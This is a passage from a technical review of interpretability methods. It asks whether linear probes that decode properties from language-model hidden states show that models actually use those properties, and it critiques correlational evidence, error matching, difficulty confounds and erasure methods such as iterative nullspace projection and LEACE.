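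The control probe, a probe for word similarity, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms (adjusted R² = 0.299, corrected p = 0.009). A second version, trained on other layers, predicted accuracy on the whole of BLiMP (p = 0.031), unlike any of the syntax probes, though the slope was very small. If a word-similarity probe can predict grammar scores, one significant result for a syntax probe is poor evidence that the models rely on syntax.

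The lack of correlation doesn't show that the models ignore syntax, either. If all 32 represent sentence structure well enough for the test, the differences in their scores will come from something else. The models might also encode structure in a way that these probes miss. Agarwal and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, reasoning that there was no correlation to explain. An intervention could still show that a model uses syntax, because it would compare the same model with and without the syntactic information.

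### When a probe reads the model's own answer

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, report a correlation of 0.98 that has little to do with whether the models use the probed information. They trained five variants of one 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and tested them on 191 multiple-choice questions. Between reading the image and answering, the models compute several extra vectors, called latents. An additional training loss pulls each latent toward a vector for the relevant part of the image.

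Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the last latent and from the hidden state that the model uses to produce its answer. Probe accuracy correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.98 for the hidden state and 0.20 for the last latent. They conclude that the information that matters for the answer lies after the latents, not in them.

The correlation of 0.98 is close to a tautology because the output head is linear, so the model chooses among the four letters by applying a linear function to that hidden state. A linear probe trained to find the correct letter from the same state should be about as accurate as the model. In the baseline variant, the probe scored 69.1 percent and the model scored 70.2 percent.

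Zhang and colleagues offer three arguments against this objection. One is that another measure of "the same hidden states", the similarity between latents and their targets, correlates with accuracy at −0.94. But that measure is computed from the latents, not from the hidden state that produces the answer, so it can't show whether a probe on that hidden state copies the model's choice.

They also argue that if probes merely reflected competence, the accuracy of the probe on the last latent would correlate with the model's accuracy too. However, that probe scored between 32.5 and 41.9 percent, and in only one variant did it beat the 37 percent that comes from always guessing A, the answer to 71 of the 191 questions. Because it decoded so little, its accuracy could hardly track competence. A third probe, trained on the average of the question's hidden states before any latent, did decode some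 information, and its accuracy correlated with the model's at 0.90, as one would expect if better variants had more informative hidden states.

Finally, a probe trained on random letters did much worse than the real one. This rules out memorization by the probe, but it doesn't test the objection that the probe reads the model's answer.

The five variants also fall into two groups, with three scoring about 70 percent and two scoring 57.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues show that the correlation stays above 0.96 when they leave out any one variant, but this never removes either group. Among the three best variants, the correlation is very close to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with five points they can only describe a pattern.

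### Training a model on a probe's loss

Researchers can train a model to represent a property better and see whether its answers improve, instead of comparing models that already differ. They add the probe's loss to the usual training loss, which adjusts the model's weights to make the property easier for the probe to read. They then compare this model with a copy trained without the extra loss. The two have the same size, design and earlier training, so any reliable gain must come from the extra loss.

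Yuchi and colleagues did this with their number-comparison models, minimizing

*L* = *L*(answers) + 0.02 · *L*(probe)

where the probe had to say whether the first number was larger. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.33 to 91.61 percent, and adding the probe's loss raised it to 94.83. Six of the seven models improved, while Llama-3.1 fell from 96.44 to 95.81 percent. About half of the total gain came from one model, a version of Qwen that rose from 84.06 to 95.19.

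Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better knowledge causes better answers. But the probe predicts whether the first number is larger, which is also the answer to the question, so its loss may help simply by training the model on the answer twice. A loss for the sizes of the numbers would better test whether the model uses those sizes, and adding one brought no improvement. Yuchi and colleagues think this was because the hidden states already encoded size very accurately.

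The experiment also isn't a direct test of the correlation, because the probes that predicted accuracy across models read the first three layers, while the added loss worked best on a probe 90 percent of the way up the network. Training could still have changed the lower layers, since the loss affects every trainable weight below the probe.

Yuchi and colleagues write in their limitations section that probing "reveals representation, not usage" and that they did not change hidden states while the model was answering. Training on a probe's loss changes weights that the model uses for many purposes, so accuracy may improve because of changes unrelated to the probed property.

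Zhang and colleagues show that training can apply a loss to vectors that the model hardly uses. They replaced the latents with zeros, with another question's latents, or with noisy versions of themselves. The largest change in accuracy was an improvement of 4.2 points. Yet accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 71.7 percent across the five ways of training the latents. Zhang and colleagues infer that the loss affected accuracy mainly by changing the language model's shared weights. This intervention is much better evidence about whether the model uses the latents than the correlation of 0.98.

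In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve Rubik's Cubes from a scrambled starting position. They used an added loss to train some models to also predict the colour of every square after each move, which the ordinary training data never showed. On the standard three-by-three cube, models trained on both tasks together solved 26.8 percent of test positions, compared with 15.0 percent for models trained on the same solutions without the extra task. The study also directly tested whether the models used the information about the squares.

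Unlike the probe's loss in the number study, the extra task doesn't supply the answer, because a model that knows the colours must still find a good move. Gupta and colleagues then used linear probes to replace the position encoded in the hidden states with a different one. They chose pairs of positions with no good next move in common and counted how often the model made a good move for the new position. Models trained to predict the colours did so more often than the others, which suggests that the extra task had increased their reliance on the encoded position.

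Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 models for each size of cube, with different amounts of colour prediction before reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions. They compared each model's probe accuracy with how much it gained from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the two-by-two cube and 0.35 for the three-by-three. Leaving out the seven models with the lowest probe accuracy raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.84. They give sensible reasons for treating those models as special cases. On the smaller cube, for example, the excluded models solved so few positions that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. Still, the three-by-three correlation changes so much when seven models are left out that it isn't a stable measure.

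Models trained more on colour prediction were also trained more overall, so these correlations could partly reflect general competence. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the total amount of data, accuracy was highest when about an eighth of it was for colour prediction. Accuracy fell beyond that because the models had too little practice at choosing moves. A useful control would be to give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on an unrelated property of the cube. For the city question, researchers could train one copy of a model to encode longitude and another to encode population, then compare how well they name countries.

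### Matched models and unrelated probes

Comparing models that do equally well on other tasks can reduce the effect of general competence. If the models with more accurate probed longitudes still name countries better, competence is a less likely explanation for the correlation. Matching models by size isn't enough: Yuchi and colleagues' seven models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, but Qwen3 is about two years newer than Llama-2 and was trained very differently.

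Statistical adjustment has a similar limit, because no benchmark measures competence perfectly. Suppose probe accuracy and task accuracy each correlate at 0.9 with true competence and have no other connection. They then correlate at 0.81 with each other. If a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with true competence, adjusting for its scores reduces that correlation only to about 0.61. Researchers could easily mistake the remaining correlation for evidence that the models use the probed information.

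Comparing several tasks within one model keeps the model's general competence fixed, so competence can't explain differences between the tasks. Li and Kim found that probes detected grammatical errors better than the model's own probabilities did in nearly every model for some kinds of sentence, while the probabilities did better for others. However, some tasks may be easier than others for both the probe and the model.

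Researchers can also use unrelated probes and tasks to check whether a correlation is specific to the probed information. For example, they could train probes for a city's longitude, population and year of founding, then test each model on naming countries, naming mayors and choosing the right form of a verb. If the longitude probe's error predicts country accuracy no better than the population probe's error does, or predicts verb accuracy as well as it predicts country accuracy, the correlation is not specific to longitude.

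A specific correlation could still come from a narrower common cause. A model trained on more text about Japan will probably learn both the longitudes of Japanese cities and their country. Comparing models that are equally accurate on other geographical questions, such as which currency each city uses, would help, but it couldn't rule out that a model learns longitudes and countries separately from the same texts.

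Training a model on false coordinates would be a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on sentences that place an obscure French town at coordinates in eastern Germany, without naming a country, and another copy on the town's true coordinates. If only the first copy then said the town was in Germany, it would probably be inferring the country from the coordinates, at least for a town it knew little about.

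## Whether a model's mistakes follow the probe's mistakes

Comparing one model's answers to different questions holds general competence fixed, whereas comparing several models, such as Yuchi and colleagues' seven, does not. If a model uses longitude to name a city's country, it should make more mistakes on cities whose longitude the probe gets wrong.

The comparison needs four counts, because the probe and the model can each be right or wrong on every item. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such counts for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged whether written responses met the criteria of a scoring rubric. A probe made the same judgments, and GPT-4o's verdicts served as the standard:

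| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 51.3% | 7.8% |
| Model wrong | 33.0% | 7.9% |

The model was wrong on 50 percent of the items that the probe got wrong (7.9 out of 15.7) and on 39 percent of the others (33.0 out of 84.3). The mistakes tend to occur together, but only weakly. However, this probe predicts the answer itself. To learn whether a model uses some property to reach its answer, researchers need a probe for that property, such as the size of each number in a sum.

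### Numbers that a probe misreads

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) looked for this link in arithmetic. The paper used models that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Each token has one fixed vector, its embedding, from which the model starts its computation. The researchers trained a probe to recover the number from the embedding. They split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others, so it could not succeed by memorising which vector belongs to which number.

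The best probe assumed that an embedding records a number's position on several waves of different lengths. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for instance, would encode the last digit. This probe recovered nearly every number in most of the models. Kadlčík and colleagues then took the calculations that each model got wrong and counted how many contained a number that the probe misread:

| Model | Addition errors | Share with a misread number | Subtraction errors | Share with a misread number |
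|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's number representations affects its arithmetic, but these shares mean little without the share of correct calculations that contain a misread number, which they do not report. If the probe misread 22 percent of the numbers, about 39 percent of all sums would contain at least one misread number, and so would about 39 percent of the errors, even if misreadings and errors were unrelated. They also note that the shares tend to be higher in models that the probe reads less well, but chance alone would produce that pattern.

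For Llama 3 1B, the missing figure can be calculated because the paper lists the four numbers that the probe misread: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 could appear in the additions, which used numbers from 1 to 499. It appears in 0.40 percent of all possible pairs but in 4.61 percent of the sums the model got wrong. If every pair was equally likely, the model got about 30 percent of the sums containing a 4 wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

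Subtraction gives the opposite result. The numbers 4, 977 and 999 appear in 0.60 percent of the possible pairs but only 0.39 percent of the pairs the model got wrong, so it did slightly better on calculations that contained them. The link in addition therefore depends on a single number, 4, which might cause trouble for reasons unrelated to the probe, since single digits have many uses in text besides stating quantities. Comparing sums containing 4 with sums containing 3 or 5, which the probe reads correctly, would help settle this.

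A misread number may also result from a flaw in the probe. The probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not follow the wave pattern, yet this model got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong. Even when a model's embeddings follow the pattern, the probe is tested on numbers it was not trained on, while the model was trained on them many times and may have learned to handle an unusual embedding.

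### Repairing the embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues also tried to fix the four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B. They froze the probe and used gradient descent to change the four embeddings until they fitted the probe's pattern. They then tested the model on calculations with one of these numbers as an input or the correct result. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent on addition and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent on multiplication.

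This edit avoids a weakness of the city experiment, where moving a city's hidden state toward its true coordinates can reveal its country. A better embedding for 4 does not reveal the answer to 327 + 4. The exception is a problem whose answer is the repaired number. Some small models use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so in those models the repair would directly change the correct answer's logit.

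The model must also use the embedding of 4 in some way when it adds 4, since only the embedding identifies the number to add. The result does not settle whether it uses the wave pattern that the probe reads or other features that identify the token. The lower error rates suggest that it uses the wave pattern, but Kadlčík and colleagues report no comparison with equal-sized changes in other directions. They concede that the scale is "anecdotal" and leave testing the repair in other models to future work. In the model they tested, about three quarters of the addition errors remained after the repair.

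Removing the problem a probe detects may not make a model's answers correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected when an earlier value in a model's reasoning was corrupt. Removing that value reduced the probe's detection rate from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. The paper concludes that what the probe detected was not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

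### Probes for the result of a calculation

In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (October 2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation from each layer's hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, these probes were more accurate on calculations the model got right than on those it got wrong. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains the wave pattern.

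However, a probe near the output partly decodes the answer the model is about to give, as Zhang and colleagues' probe did. We would therefore expect this difference there whatever method the model uses.

Štefánik and colleagues also counted how often a probe at any layer recovered the correct result. Turning their figures into failure rates gives:

| Operation | Model's accuracy | No probe finds the result, model right | No probe finds the result, model wrong |
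|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 0.03% | 43.2% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.1% | 73.7% |
| Division | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

For multiplication, this means the model was wrong on 23 percent of the calculations where every probe failed and on 4 percent of the others. For division, the model was wrong 94 percent of the time, and the probes failed equally often whether it was right or wrong. The probes may have succeeded so often in division partly because a correct reading at any one layer counted as a success and many quotients are probably small numbers that are easy to guess.

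Štefánik and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. For each of multiplication and division, they found the three layers that most often turned a correct probe reading into a wrong one, then removed each layer in turn. Accuracy improved in all three cases for division but in only one of three for multiplication, where it rose from 90.38 to 92.91 percent. The probe's mistakes can help locate a harmful layer, but not reliably.

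### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Many studies report the reverse case, where a probe recovers the correct answer on questions that the model gets wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model pairs of three-digit numbers to add. The model made mistakes on only about 1 percent of them, so they built a set of 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. Nearly every mistake involved the first digit, so they trained their probes to predict that digit.

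Three of the four kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 percent of the time in the last layers. Sun and colleagues say this holds whether or not the model answers correctly, and the overall accuracy supports this claim. If half the model's answers were wrong and all of a probe's mistakes fell on that half, the probe would still recover the correct digit in at least 80 percent of those cases. Probes for the digit the model was about to give did about as well, so the hidden state contained information about both digits.

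The probes might have done the addition themselves, using the two numbers in the question. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 and found that they could read the individual digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes for the sum did well only in much deeper layers, which suggests that they were not simply adding the two numbers. This isn't conclusive, because deeper layers may store the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than find a clean copy of it.

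The probe that scored 0.739 on trials where the model had picked the wrong value comes from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (February 2026). The prompts gave values to two names, added filler text after each and then asked for the value of the first name. Increasing each stretch of filler from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the probe's accuracy on failed trials to 0.390. In a variant that asked for the first of several values given to the same name, the probe scored 0.354 with 256 tokens and 0.124 with 512. It still decoded the correct value more often than chance, but much less often as the task became harder.

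The paper describes the correct value on these trials as "encoded but not used". It measures use by how much information the model's answers carry about the correct value, which is different from whether the model relies on that value. A model may use the correct value to raise that value's logit, yet give another answer because a competing value has a higher logit. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to change the correct value in the hidden state on failed trials and see whether the correct value's logit fell.

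A model can also use a property correctly and fail at a later step. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined sums whose numbers the model first had to recall from facts. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers could usually still be decoded, but the sum could not. The sum appeared among the top decoded numbers 10 to 16 times more often when the model was right. These failures don't show that the model adds without using the numbers. Similarly, when a probe decodes the correct longitude but the model names the wrong country, the model may only have failed to get from the longitude to the country.

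Information can also reach the output without showing in the model's answer, which makes it easy to overlook. If a model always scores one candidate too high, it will often choose wrongly, but a decoder that corrects for this bias can still identify the right candidate from the logits. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* fitted the same kind of decoder to the last hidden state and to the model's logits for the candidate answers. On the questions that the model got wrong late in training, the hidden-state decoder did not clearly outperform the logit decoder. The experiment had only 250 test trials in all, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

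The share of items that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong is, by itself, weak evidence about whether their mistakes are related. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked seven models to count the entries in lists. For each model, this share was within 0.02 of the share expected if the probe's mistakes and the model's were independent. The paper rightly treats this result as no evidence of anything special, but the result doesn't show that the mistakes are unrelated either. For a probe with an accuracy of 0.95 and a model with an accuracy of 0.30, independence predicts a share of 0.665. If the model were wrong on every item that the probe got wrong, the share would be 0.65, which is still within 0.02 of that prediction.

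### Difficulty as a common cause

Using one model holds competence fixed, but some questions are still harder than others. A model may have learned little about an obscure town, so the probe misplaces the town and the model gets its country wrong. These mistakes will then occur together even if the model never uses longitude.

Suppose half of 2,000 items are easy, with the probe and the model each wrong 10 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 50 percent of the time. Within each half, their mistakes are independent:

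| Items | Model wrong when the probe misreads | Model wrong when the probe reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Hard | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| All | 260 of 600 (43%) | 340 of 1,400 (24%) |

Across all items, the model is wrong almost twice as often when the probe misreads the property, but there is no link within the easy items or within the hard ones. The gap arises because five sixths of the misread items are hard, compared with just over a third of the rest. Testing more items would only make the gap more statistically significant.

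In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a probe to predict an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's eventual answer before the model had written any of its reasoning. On most datasets, the model was more likely to answer a question wrongly when the probe had mispredicted its answer. Because the probe predicted the model's answer rather than information the model needed for the task, its mistakes can hardly be a sign that such information was missing. More likely, the correlation arises because the model's answers to hard questions are both less accurate and harder to predict.

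Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tried to separate how hard a puzzle is from how well probes can decode its solution. They showed vision-language models a set of cards that gave each item's cost, weight, colour and other attributes, and asked for the one selection that met all the constraints. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 53 percent of puzzles with four cards, 18 percent with six and 5.75 percent with eight. The average score of probes for whether a given card belonged to the solution also fell, from 0.98 with four cards to 0.69 with eight, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Pooling puzzles of different sizes would therefore link the probes' mistakes to the model's even if the two were unrelated at every size.

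Dai and colleagues therefore trained and scored their probes separately for each number of cards, with 400 puzzles per group. They also trained another kind of probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On the same scale, that probe scored 0.74 with four cards, 0.55 with six and 0.58 with eight. Based on the model's success rates, a predictor based only on the number of cards would score 0.78 on the three groups combined, so a pooled probe could score well just by detecting the number of cards.

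Grouping puzzles by size does not remove every difference in difficulty. Among the four-card puzzles, the Qwen model's success rate ranged from 39 to 71 percent, depending on the settings used to generate them. For cities, researchers could limit the comparison to cities that appear about equally often in text, but frequency is also an imperfect measure of difficulty.

Comparing two models would provide a further check. If the probe's mistakes on one model predict both models' wrong answers equally well, the probe is probably failing on cities that are hard for any model. If a model uses the probed information, the probe's mistakes on that model should predict its wrong answers better than another model's, because a model can only use its own hidden states.

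### Whether the wrong answers match

Counting mistakes leaves out which wrong answers were given. If a probe reads 4 as 9 and the model uses the same representation, the model should answer 336 when asked for 327 + 4. If the question were just hard for both the probe and the model, a wrong answer would be more likely, but not 336 in particular. This test needs questions with many possible answers, because a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response meets a criterion, has only one wrong answer.

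For cities, a match may still be a coincidence, because some wrong answers are common. Suppose a model names the wrong country for 100 French towns, and the probe places 50 of them in Germany and 50 in Spain. If the model answers "Germany" for 30 of the first 50 and 28 of the second 50, then Germany is its usual mistake for French towns, wherever the probe places them. Researchers could shuffle the probe's readings among these 100 towns many times to see how many matches chance would produce.

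Neuroscientists have long used mistakes in a similar way. When an animal responds correctly, its brain activity could reflect either what it saw or what it chose to do, and only its mistakes can distinguish the two. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* compared correct and incorrect trials with the same stimulus. Activity on the two kinds of trial was fairly similar in the primary visual cortex (a correlation of 0.47), but not in parietal (0.05) or frontal motor areas (0.06). A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by training a longitude probe only on cities whose country the model names correctly, then applying it to the others. If the probe places a French town in Germany when the model answers "Germany", the hidden state matches the model's answer rather than the town's true position. If the probe still places the town in France, the hidden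 state contained the correct position and the mistake arose elsewhere.

*MINT*, a software toolbox for neuroscience, includes a measure of this overlap called intersection information. It estimates how much of the information in neural activity concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. The calculation uses recorded activity without intervention, so a signal that no later brain area uses could still score well if it copies one that affects the choice.

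Matching mistakes also cannot show which of two correlated properties the model uses. In the toy world with two countries, the model ignores a city's position within its country, yet its mistakes closely match those of the equal-weight probe, because noise in the country signal causes all the mistakes of both. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an error of more than 1 counts as a misreading, the probe misreads 32 percent of cities. The model names the wrong country for half of those cities and for none of the others. Whenever the model is wrong, the probe's reading is also too far toward the wrong country.

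Distance from the border would help to show whether a model relies on the longitude that the probe reads, as it would with pushes along a longitude probe. A model that did would make more mistakes on towns near the border than on distant towns with equally large probe errors, but the model in the toy world would not.

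## Removing the information and measuring the loss in accuracy

Researchers can compare a probe's mistakes with a model's without changing the hidden states. They can also remove a property from the hidden states, run the remaining layers, and count how many more mistakes the model makes. If the model relies on the property, its accuracy should fall. Unlike Chen and colleagues' gradient ascent, removal has a natural stopping point, when a newly trained probe can do no better than guess.

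### Erasing a property step by step

The usual method is iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), which used it to keep classifiers from exploiting attributes such as gender. It begins with an ordinary linear probe. Dividing the probe's weights by their length gives a direction *ŵ*, and a projection removes the hidden state's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*) *ŵ*

After this step, a longitude probe predicts the same longitude for every city. But a new probe can often still recover the property, because several directions may each carry part of it. The researcher trains a second probe on the projected hidden states, projects out its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. Multiplying the projections gives one matrix that erases the property from any hidden state. A probe for a property with many classes has a list of weights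 for each class, so each round can remove many directions.

The last step is to put the hidden state, with the information erased, back into the model and measure accuracy on the task. Deleting any directions lowers accuracy somewhat, regardless of what they encode, so the standard control is to delete the same number of random directions.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure to test which linguistic properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased six properties from its final hidden states, which have 768 dimensions. In their first experiment, the input included the word that BERT had to predict, so its accuracy began at 94 percent:

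| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
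| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy much more than random deletion did. The same comparison is not very informative for grammatical relations, because only 30 dimensions remained and BERT failed either way. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet erasing them did not lower accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. They report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.871). They calculated it from six properties, and a correlation from a sample that small must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

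The result also depends on how one measures decodability. The probe for names scored 93.5 percent, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.1. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline, the correlation with lost accuracy becomes 0.77. In a second experiment, which hid each word from BERT, the correlation between lost accuracy and raw probe accuracy was −0.71. In the first experiment, ranking the properties by lost accuracy also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of deleted directions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that deleting different numbers of directions makes it hard to compare the importance of different properties. The phrase boundaries are a better argument than the correlation, since one decodable property that the model doesn't need is enough to show that decodability doesn't guarantee use.

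BERT's mistakes also fit a loss of information about which kind of word comes next, rather than general damage. In the experiment with hidden words, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, while random deletion left it at 72.9 percent. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent after the erasure. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 conjunctions, determiners and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

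In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each erased hidden state and retraining the output layer. In the first experiment, this raised accuracy to 97.3 percent for the 12 tags but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasure must have removed other information as well. Retraining may also let the model compensate for other damage, which weakens a full recovery as evidence that erasure removed only the property.

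### Collateral damage

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the first experiment for three of the properties. Iterative projection needed 765 directions to erase the 45 tags, compared with 585 in the first experiment. Deleting 765 random directions reduced BERT's accuracy more than erasing the tags did.

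They compared this method with two gentler ones. Mean projection takes the average hidden state for each class, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and projects out the resulting directions in a single round. LEACE also uses one round and comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. The table shows word accuracy after each kind of erasure, followed by accuracy after deleting equally many random directions:

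| Property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

Probes could do little better than guess after any of the three methods. Erasing the 45 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 80 points with iterative projection, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, so most of the loss under iterative projection was not needed to remove the tags. Mean projection and LEACE still lowered BERT's accuracy far more than their random controls did. This makes the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech stronger than it was in 2020, although the figures come from single runs.

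*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found something similar for gender. One mean projection removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Most of the other effects of the 35 rounds appeared after linear probes could no longer predict gender.

Deleting fewer directions does not help if those directions also encode something else. Kumar and colleagues proved that when a probe has learned a mixture of two properties, the first round of iterative projection damages both, and later rounds cannot repair the damage. With enough rounds, the hidden state can shrink to zero. In their experiments, erasing a property from a classifier that did not use it either lowered the classifier's accuracy or made the classifier start to depend on the property. Someone using amnesic probing would take the lower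 accuracy as evidence that the classifier had used the property.

Even a single, precisely targeted projection has this problem. In the toy world with two countries, the model uses only the country signal *u*, not the position *v*, but both correlate with longitude. If cities are spread evenly across each country, the only combination of the two that doesn't correlate with longitude is *u* − 3*v*. A projection that removes all linear information about longitude therefore replaces *u* with a multiple of *u* − 3*v*. Accuracy falls from 84 to 67 percent, although the model never used a city's position within its country. Erasing a city's longitude relative to its country's average would remove only *v*, and accuracy would stay at 84 percent.

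### Refitting the probe

Many studies delete only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result is weak evidence about whether a model needs the property. Suppose, as before, that a hidden state contains two copies of a property *y*, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction gives *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but *y* is still present, and a new probe can read it perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it was reading the first copy and stays the same if it was reading the second.

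Training a new probe on the altered hidden states, called the refit check, reveals this. Jiang applied it to small four-layer networks of five designs: a transformer, two versions of a newer design called Mamba, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each network learned to track one thing while reading a sequence: whether the number of ones so far was odd (the parity task), the current order of three objects (the permutation task), or how many brackets were open (the bracket task). After one deletion, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

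Jiang then used iterative projection, with a limit of 100 directions out of 128, and expressed the damage as a share of what the network had to lose:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A relative loss of 1 means that the network's accuracy is no better than chance. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design for parity and permutations, the average relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting the same number of random directions gave a relative loss of at most 0.039. Deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 percent, although an appendix gives larger figures for parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer.

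Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the representations that probes read. For these two tasks, that was close to certain in advance, because the probe reads exactly what the network has to output, and in eight of the ten combinations the erasure was in the last layer. A network can hardly give the right answer if its final hidden state doesn't contain that answer. The experiment is more valuable as a test of the method, because it shows that deleting one direction can leave accuracy almost unchanged even where the information must be necessary.

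The erasure was also often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one network reached the limit of 100 directions before its probes fell to chance. The LSTM's relative loss on parity was 0.97, yet new probes still recovered the parity with 86 percent accuracy. The deletion had removed the form of the answer that the output layer uses, but not the answer itself, which is Jiang's own objection to deleting one direction. The result for the second version of Mamba is easier to interpret, because the relative loss was also 0.97 but new probes scored only 0.517 on parity, where guessing scores 0.5.

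The tenth combination, the first version of Mamba on parity, averaged only 0.46. In one of its four networks, 23 deletions brought new probes down to 0.514, but the network lost no accuracy. Jiang presents this as a case where linear probes can't decode the property and the network still solves the task. The deletions were made in the last layer, so no later layer could have recomputed the parity. The output stage must have used parity information that remained in the hidden state in some form the linear probes had missed.

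Rozanova and colleagues found the same puzzling result in larger models. Their inference problems replace one noun phrase with another, such as changing "she has a dog" to "she has an animal". The right answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the sentence reverses the inference, as "she has no dog" does. One model answered 79.8 percent of these problems correctly. Erasing the information about both properties changed its accuracy by 0.3 points. Erasing the information about the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, though in another model it lowered accuracy by 16.5.

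The erasure had failed, because a classifier that is still right 78 percent of the time is a probe that can read the answer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that hidden states with many dimensions store such information redundantly, so that deleting a few directions leaves most of it in place. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy then rose quickly as they added directions for the relation between the phrases. Those directions contained information that the model could use, even though removing them had not lowered its accuracy.

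Jiang's bracket task is more informative about the networks themselves, because the erasure took place in earlier layers and later layers could have recomputed the count. Deleting 100 random directions was very damaging in this task, so Jiang compared deleting 32 targeted directions with deleting 32 random ones. The targeted deletions caused a relative loss of 0.83 in the transformer and 0.56 to 0.67 in the two Mambas, while the random ones caused a loss of less than 0.04. But even after 100 deletions, new probes scored between 0.31 and 0.45, well above the chance rate of 0.09. These networks clearly depend on the deleted directions, but the experiment doesn't show how they would perform without any information about the brackets.

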